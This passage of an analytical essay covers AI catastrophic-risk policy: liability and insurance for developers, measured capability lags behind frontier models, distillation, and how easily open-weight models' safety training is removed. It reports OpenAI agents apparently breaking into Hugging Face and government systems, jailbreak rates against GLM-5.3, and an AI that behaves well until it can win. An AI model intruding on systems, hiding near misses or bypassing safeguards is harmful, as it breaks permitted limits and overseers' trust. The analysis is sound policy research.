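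The incidents of 2026 partly answer the point about finding related accidents. The Hugging Face attack and the intrusions into government websites were the kind of near misses for which Weil wants courts to award damages. But those damages would also give companies a strong reason to keep near misses quiet. Jackson writes that OpenAI apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, even though it faced no such damages. Liability for near misses would need a duty to report them, with a penalty for failing to report that is larger than the damages for the near miss itself. Even then, liability for near misses would not reach an AI that behaves well until it can win, because that AI would not produce any.

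### Compulsory cover and the state as insurer

Weil and others would also require developers to buy insurance before they train or release dangerous models, so a developer that could not get cover could not legally do either. If the law required $100 billion of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $1 billion a year on a developer with a 1% annual risk of a full payout, and $100 million on one that used the method to cut that risk to 0.1%. The premium would fall by roughly $900 million, more than the method costs, even if the developer were worth very little.

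American nuclear reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion, so operators have a financial interest in one another's safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for frontier AI, in which developers would be liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Insurers would then monitor the developers, advise them and press governments for stricter rules. A shared fund among the ten developers would give nine of them a reason to care whether the tenth used the method.

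But $16 billion is far below $100 billion, let alone $1 trillion, and private insurers might refuse to offer enough coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers could still reduce risk at the frontier if the law made them concentrate on catastrophes and encouraged developers to form a specialised, jointly owned insurer. It proposes barring developers from meeting the insurance requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since that would bring in no outside inspector. It also says that existential risks are commercially uninsurable.

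*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests that the government should insure what the market will not, and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Because there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate that risk, officials would ask experts, including the developers, to estimate it, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Developers would pay every year, so the fee would give them a reason to reduce even the risk of extinction. The threat of a lawsuit cannot do this, because nobody would be left to sue. The government could spend the money on safety research.

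The fee could be lower for developers that adopted a proven method, because experts could reduce their risk estimates for them. But it would be a tax that officials set and enforce, rather than a standard that spreads through ordinary commerce. A small developer might avoid it by not declaring what it was training, and a foreign developer might avoid it by operating only in its own country.

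## How quickly new AI capabilities reach other developers

The capability lag is the time between the best model reaching a level of ability and another group of models reaching it. During that time, a careful leader can persuade other developers, restrain them or prepare for them. A developer that no customer, court or insurer can influence is therefore less of a worry if it needs ten years to build what the leader has today than if it needs six months.

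The ten-developer example shows how much the lag lowers the risk. If all ten developers can build a dangerous AI from the first day, and the other nine adopt the leader's method after 18 months, the chance of catastrophe over four years is 56%. If the other nine can build a dangerous AI only four months after the leader, and still adopt the method in month 18, the chance falls to 48%. With a lag of eight months, it falls to 38%.

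### How an ability spreads

Other developers can learn from what the leaders publish, but leaders now publish less. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggested that new algorithms were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Secrecy may not delay other developers for long, though. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to build one, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later.

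Training also gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability about 3.6-fold a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At that rate of decline, matching it would cost up to $28 million after one year, $8 million after two and $2.2 million after three, though algorithms for language models may not improve at the same pace as those for image recognition.

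Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to train the model, so they can gain its capabilities as soon as the theft is complete. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and large terrorist groups as possible thieves. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, everyone can immediately use the model without training it.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Cheaper training helps the leaders as well as their followers. Pilz and colleagues express this with the formula *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). A developer invests *i* dollars, the function *f*ₕ converts the money into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts the operations into the model's performance, *p*. As both functions improve over time, a given performance costs less each year (the "access effect") and a given budget buys better performance (the "performance effect").

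Suppose a large company, a smaller firm and an individual each have a different, fixed budget for training AI models. The large company is the first to train a model with some new ability. As training gets cheaper, the smaller firm can afford to train one too, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large company has moved on to more capable models that the others can't afford. In practice, the leaders also increase their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost about 20 times that three years later.

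Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will usually appear first at a few large developers. Governments can therefore deal with the worst risks by supervising those few, but only for a time. A developer may also lose part of its lead without noticing, because some dangerous abilities are discovered only after people have started using a model.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when an ability can only improve up to a limit. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by doing it better. Some dangerous abilities may work the same way. Once several developers have models good enough to help someone make a known pathogen, it matters little that the leader's model could give clearer instructions.

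### Distillation and the six Chinese companies

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records its answers and, where possible, its written reasoning, and trains its own model on them. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of breaking such rules since at least late 2024. They say the companies collected billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly got around American companies' bans on users in China by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also allegedly shared premium subscriptions among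 teams of developers to save money, and switched automatically to another supplier when one blocked them. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew.

The agencies published lists of the models each company had copied, and the list for DeepSeek only partly fits their account. They say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But most of those models did not exist when the original R1 came out in January 2025, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was not released until the end of September 2025. Copying the listed models could well explain some of the later versions of R1 and V3. It does not explain how DeepSeek first built a reasoning model, because the only listed models available then were from the GPT-4 family, which did not reason in that way.

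The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique in AI research, but they object to the scale on which these companies used it and to the ways the companies avoided detection. They also say distillation made the companies' development much faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek gathered by distillation. None of this measures how much of the companies' progress came from copying.

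Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's overall index, with about a ninth to a twelfth of the computation. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation threefold a year, they would account for a factor of about 1.7 over that period. The rest could come from distillation, a more efficient design or weaknesses that the index doesn't measure. Distillation could therefore have contributed a lot, but the comparison isn't enough to determine how much.

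Distilling a model requires querying it, so copying can start only when the leader releases the model or somebody steals access to it. The three agencies advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to alter their models' answers to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful. A company could protect itself better by keeping its best model private, but then it would earn nothing from selling access.

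### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. They measure the lag as the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model can match. Epoch AI published general estimates in October 2025 and May 2026, and its page *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for cyber ability, which is skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined two Chinese models in 2026. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), compared cyber abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

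| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | 4 months |
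| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score. For the first estimate, it measured how long open-weight models took to match each score that a closed model had reached, then averaged the delays since January 2023. The 90% confidence interval was wide, from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes closed completely, as in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

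For the second estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the method changed and the first estimate had a wide interval.

CAISI estimates models' abilities with a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), and finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December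 2025 in general ability and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber ability.

AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On one simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

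### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train their models on public test questions, or on very similar ones, which inflates their scores. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some whose questions are not public.

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
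| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 99% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 46% | 79% |

The public tests here are also easier, so the top models all score near 100% and the results no longer show which is better. But an analysis of 17 sets of tests found the same pattern. It recorded when the first closed model passed each score, such as 50% or 55%, and how many months later the first open-weight model did. The lag was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and have grown since. The lag on private tests may be a little overstated, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly.

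Tests with private questions do not always show a long lag. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on AISI's short cyber tasks, the same as on CAISI's public cyber tests. This suggests that Z.ai had nearly caught up in cyber skills in particular, at least on short tasks that need little planning.

The estimated lag also depends on the definition of catching up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, counting an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled test results. When it required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the estimate rose to six months.

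Each of these figures gives the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model has matched, which may differ from the time developers will need to match today's best closed model. AISI warned in July that its figure did not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, so open-weight developers improving only at the old rate would need about seven months longer than usual to match it.

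### How long a lead really lasts

The measurements use model release dates, but a leader has the capability as soon as training is finished. Epoch AI points out that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or business reasons. Followers also test their models before release, so the real lead is the measured lag, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower did. If the leader waited three months and the follower one, a measured lag of four months would mean a real lead of six.

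An open-weight release shows when almost anyone could have a capability, but a careful leader worries first about its closest competitor, which may be another closed developer. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 156.6 in February, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 156.2 a week before GPT-5.5 came out. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The best open-weight model that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. OpenAI therefore had a lead of several months over anyone relying on open-weight models, but hardly any lead over Google and Anthropic.

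Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. An individual with a good graphics card can therefore run models only about a year behind those of the richest companies, provided somebody else has trained and published them.

### What a few months are worth

The nonprofit METR measures AI ability by "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months. If a follower lags by *L* months, the leader's models can therefore handle tasks 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as the follower's can. The last column is calculated for a leader with a 27-hour horizon,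 the longest that METR found for a public model on its new, harder tasks.

| Lag | Leader's tasks compared with the follower's | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times as long | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 times as long | 7 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 times as long | 5.8 hours |

If the follower is four months behind, its AI can do a day and a half of work at a time when the leader's can do about three working days. If it is eight months behind, its AI can do less than one day.

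The ratios depend only on the doubling time, which is more reliable than METR's estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 10% change in the doubling time would put the ratio for eight months between about 4.1 and 5.5.

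A more serious concern is that test tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measured horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If horizons in real work doubled only every seven months, an eight-month lag would correspond to tasks 2.2 times as long, rather than 4.7 times.

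When progress is faster, a lag of the same length leaves followers further behind. Since late 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index had risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the 8-point gap Epoch found between closed and open-weight models in 2026 would take almost seven months to close. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found progress at Anthropic running at about twice its earlier speed, probably mostly because AI now does much of the research. At double the pace, 8 points is about three and a half months of progress.

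A larger gap in ability helps a careful leader if it wants to defend others against weaker AIs. But if a certain level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the larger gap gives the leader no extra time, because followers reach that level after the same number of months however far the leader has advanced.

### Yudkowsky's six months

Yudkowsky argued that a safe but weak AI would protect nobody, and imagined Facebook's laboratory destroying the world six months later. Six months was not a careful estimate, but it falls within the range of measured lags for open-weight models, roughly four to eight months. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause.

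Karnofsky's imaginary company, Magma, had at least six months before anyone else was likely to deploy something comparable. In 2026, no leading developer seems to have had that long a lead over its closest rivals, unless it kept a much better model to itself. For example, Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and it scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old.

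Yudkowsky also guessed that five more developers would gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. Nobody can test that yet, but GPT-5 gives a rough comparison. It came out in August 2025 with a score of 150 on the same index. By 20 April 2026, less than nine months later, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba had all reached that score.

A dangerous AI might spread more slowly than GPT-5 did. Its developer could refuse to sell access, which would prevent distillation, and might use the AI to improve its research faster than its rivals could improve theirs. To keep its lead, the developer would also have to guard the weights far better than companies do now, because theft would end that lead in a day.

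## Whether safety survives when model weights are published

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up its lead, just as it would if the weights were stolen. Several leading developers publish theirs, often for good reasons. But solving alignment does not make publication safe, because anyone who downloads the model can change it.

Companies that keep their weights private train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and close the accounts of suspicious customers. They can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that few of these protections work once the weights are public. People who run a model on their own computers can switch off the filters, and nobody sees what they ask it. OpenAI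 could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working.

Publishing weights also increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. In the ten-developer example, the risk fell to 9.6% once all ten had adopted the leader's method. Suppose one of them then publishes its weights, and each group that retrains the model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The total risk is then 18% with 100 such groups and 67% with 1,000. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how a small risk per group can add up to more than the reduction the ten developers achieved.

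### Refusals, loyalty and aims

Retraining can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, stop following its developer's aims, or gain dangerous aims of its own. A solution to alignment would protect against some of these much better than others.

Solving alignment would do almost nothing to preserve a model's refusals once its weights are published. An AI that reliably serves its user will also serve an attacker. It will not lie to them, sabotage the plan or abandon the task for its own aims, so in this case better alignment makes the attack more dangerous.

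The developer can instead train the AI to follow rules that forbid some requests, whoever makes them. This works while the developer controls the AI. After publication, the new owner chooses the training, and any reliable method for giving an AI its trainer's intended aims would work for the new owner too. Leike's remark about how easily someone could make an "evil version" of Claude supports this point. A developer might try to build an AI that resists any change to its aims, but an AI that resists its owner's corrections is close to what people fear about loss of control.

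Solving alignment would help most against AI developing dangerous aims that nobody intended. Criminals, like companies, want an AI that obeys them, so most new owners would want to keep this protection. They could still damage it by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safety training. A small company that adapts a model may not have the tests to notice.

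Tse and colleagues work for Z.ai and for Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. They do not list loss of control among the risks that publishing weights increases, because they see no substantial evidence that it does, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because experiments on retrained models mostly measure refusals and knowledge, rather than what the models would do if they could act unnoticed. Tse and colleagues do warn that faults in a popular model spread to products built on it and that its developer cannot make anyone install a correction, and both problems would apply if the fault were a hidden aim.

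### How easily safety training comes off

People can undo safety training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test. It tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of each to find the most damaging settings. A modification counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, since a model that has lost its knowledge is little use to an attacker. Answers to harmful requests were then rated from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. None of the models' usual safety training survived the worst modification. All 21 scored above 0.74, including five that had received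 extra training meant to resist such changes. The models were small, with up to eight billion parameters.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to remove its safeguards, and focuses on determined attackers. But one skilled person can publish the altered version for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. Size gives some protection for now. Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to be able to run and retrain models as large as GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026 and which has 753 billion parameters.

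Researchers have proposed many ways to train models so that their safeguards resist later changes. Those who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small update to the weights. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. Some lasted longer, but the models usually lost general knowledge and fluency.

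*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) states that no known method can definitively prevent harmful retraining. It also distinguishes accidents from attacks, which affects how useful a partial defence is. If a bank retrains a model to answer customers' questions, safeguards that wear off slowly may last until the retraining is finished. An attacker will keep retraining, so a defence can only make the attack more expensive.

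### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model cannot reveal what it never learned, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed biology material related to biological weapons from the training data instead of suppressing the knowledge after training. A word filter flagged every document containing two or more words from a list, and a small classifier then judged the content of the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. The full process used less than 1% of the computing power of training.

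They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used harmless questions about related biology. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because a model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer. On a harder form of the test, which did not show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

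The main result was that the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly defeated "circuit breaking", a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

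Filtering had a different weakness. When the question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it.

| Defence | Hostile retraining | Answer supplied in a passage | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Resists 10,000 steps | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails much sooner | Resists | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resists | Resists | Fails |

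O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is true of a single fact, but a capable AI agent could search hundreds of papers and combine their contents. Casper and colleagues know of no comparison of large models with and without the relevant knowledge on such complex tasks. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the subject. This did not help, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

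The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. It was larger than earlier tests of this kind, but a government or wealthy company could run a far larger one, and the experiment does not show whether the filtering would withstand that. Casper and colleagues think even thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars on some models. If so, the main obstacle would be collecting the dangerous text. Their paper shares several contributors with *Deep Ignorance*, including Casper and O'Brien, so the most encouraging figures still come from the people who developed the method.

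Later evidence is mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a promising study by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as GLM-5.3. Evo 2, a DNA model, was first trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, but it gained some worrying abilities when researchers retrained it on them. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, and developers rarely publish them.

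Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for whole areas of science, so it could keep a published model from knowing much about pathogens. It seems to work much less well for simple tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which means it could not ensure that the model stays loyal or well-intentioned. Hacking knowledge is harder still to filter out, because the people who repair software need the same knowledge as the people who attack it.

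Another limit of removing documents before training is that models may still gain cyber skills later by practising tasks. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model was built on the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training, during which its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Its score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

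### Why developers publish

Alignment research benefits from open weights. Researchers need a model's parameters to study how it works inside, and a company's paid service does not normally reveal them. Open weights also let researchers check a developer's claims and repeat each other's experiments. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outside researchers study a reasoning model close to the frontier. If one company claimed to have solved alignment, publishing a model would be one of the best ways to let sceptics check.

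Hospitals and law firms can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending private records to a supplier. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it to their own language. Open weights also help defenders. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems.

Open weights also spread power, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a benefit alongside safety research. Scher and colleagues worried that between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. If everybody could download a comparable model, those few would have much less of an advantage. But downloading a model gives people only the capabilities the publisher had some months ago, not the chips to train the next one.

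The benefit of publishing an aligned model is hard to separate from the risk. Christiano's argument for defence works best when people with aligned AIs hold most resources, and publishing an aligned model is a quick way to get there. Herd argues that every additional owner of a sufficiently powerful AI is another person who might strike first. Christiano and Herd are both describing the spread of capable, obedient AI, and they disagree mainly about whether an attacker could win before the others responded.

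### How much risk a release adds

Defenders of open release say people should judge a model by its "marginal risk", the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models, search engines and textbooks already allow. On this view, stopping one release protects nobody if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The NTIA, an American government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to monitor them and act if they became more dangerous.

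*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can jailbreak even heavily protected closed models. Researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model through its developer's customisation service. A company that discovers this can close the account and fix the fault, but nobody can do either for a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Attackers can also study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

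GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, gave this dispute a specific case. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models would greatly speed up the threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks.

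That comparison is less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which by Z.ai's own figures was well ahead of the other open-weight models on the same benchmark. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never got past those of protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can also help defenders.

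The marginal-risk argument is sound for a model well behind the others, and Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks in that case. It is weaker as a general rule. If two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing to the risk, but the public is exposed to the danger anyway. Small increases also compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the one before leave it 63% higher than at the start, although no single increase looks alarming. The argument also doesn't justify publishing a model far ahead of all others, since nothing comparable would be available. A developer that has solved alignment for a new, more dangerous generation of models and wants to publish one is in this position.

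### What releasers do before publishing

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Six described some safety filtering of training data, though sometimes only in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported that it had retrained its model, gpt-oss, as an attacker might, before publishing it. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it gradually. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these safeguards. Developers may have done more than they wrote down, but Casper and colleagues point out that private companies have little incentive to work on durable safeguards, which are costly to develop and never permanent.

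Z.ai went further in 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access during the delay. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before.

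The extra safeguards included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone running the weights themselves can leave these out. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the licence, which requires a security review only from organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service. This may make large cloud companies more careful, but it will not deter criminals. The model card gives results for 16 tests of ability and none for safeguards. People downloaded the model more than 410,000 times in a month.

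In November, Tse and colleagues set out stricter standards. Developers should remove a model's safeguards themselves, measure the worst it can do, and compare this with what is already available. They should also set lower danger thresholds than for a closed model, because they cannot intervene after release. A model whose risks stay broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining can be published in full. One with higher but tolerable risks should get a restricted or staged release, and one that crosses a red line should stay unpublished. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But GLM-5.3 was eventually published in full, and Fasano and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether it belonged in the lowest risk category.

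A developer can choose a release between open and closed by giving vetted researchers access to the weights, or by publishing most of a model and keeping the rest on its own servers. The second option makes the model slower, and Casper and colleagues warn that attackers might reconstruct the missing part.

American companies have mostly kept their strongest models closed. OpenAI and Anthropic favour keeping frontier models closed, while *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as supporters of open weights. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Its successor, Mythos 5, was still restricted in August, when Z.ai released a somewhat weaker model to everyone. Z.ai's release therefore determined how long defenders had before the public got a similar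 model, even though Anthropic was still restricting its own.

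## How capable an aligned AI must be to protect against other projects

A developer that is careful only with its own models cannot keep dangerous abilities scarce for long, as Z.ai's release showed, so it may have to use its aligned AI to deal with other developers' systems. That AI must be capable enough to make a difference, but a more capable AI is harder to align and can do more damage if the developer has made a mistake. If a weak AI were enough, the developer could start with the methods it already has, but Yudkowsky thinks no weak AI could do the job.

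### The claim that no pivotal weak act exists

In point 7 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky considers the hope for a "pivotal weak act", in which an AI too weak to be dangerous would be used to protect the world from later AGI projects. "Weak" describes the AI, not the act. Talking every government into a ban would be peaceful, but it would not be weak in this sense if it required an AI that could talk anyone into anything.

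A pivotal weak act has to meet three conditions:

- The AI is safe because it is weak, so nobody has to rely on its good intentions.
- The result stops every later project from destroying the world, and not just the closest competitor.
- People could not already do the same thing without the AI.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI cannot be both capable enough to stop dangerous projects and too weak to be dangerous itself. The people running those projects do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. To beat them, a developer needs an AI that can do things its own staff were not close to working out. Such an AI would be dangerous if it turned against its owners.

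Yudkowsky argues that a developer cannot get round this by building an AI that is powerful at one useful task and nothing else, because abilities carry over to similar tasks. An AI that learns to drive red cars, for example, can also drive blue ones. In point 11, he adds that nobody knows a pivotal task that an AI could learn through millions of harmless, easily repeated exercises. A developer could not train an AI through a thousand failed attempts to burn the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to do something very unlike its training and stay aligned while doing it.

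In point 9, Yudkowsky concludes that the developer must run an AI that could kill everyone but does not. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the features that keep it stable.

The argument is strongest if other projects arrive soon. Yudkowsky speaks of another project destroying the world within six months, a year or three years, which leaves time only for something drastic. The measured lags of four to eight months support his view of how fast others catch up, but they do not show that those projects will build unaligned AI. That depends on whether they have adopted the leader's method.

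He also assumes that people fail to protect themselves because they are not clever enough, but sometimes they have too few workers. Checking the old software in every hospital doesn't take a genius, but there are not enough engineers to do it. An AI that did ordinary expert work a million times over could achieve something new without any superhuman ideas. That many tireless experts could also be dangerous, but the danger would depend on how people used and monitored them as well as on how clever each one was.

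### Four candidates

| Candidate | Safe because weak? | Stops every later project? | Impossible without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that persuade governments | Mostly | Only if governments act | Yes |
| Finding and repairing security flaws | No | No | Yes, on a large scale |
| Verifying treaties | Possibly | Only with enforcement | Partly |
| Speeding up alignment research | Disputed | Not directly | Yes, at the necessary speed |

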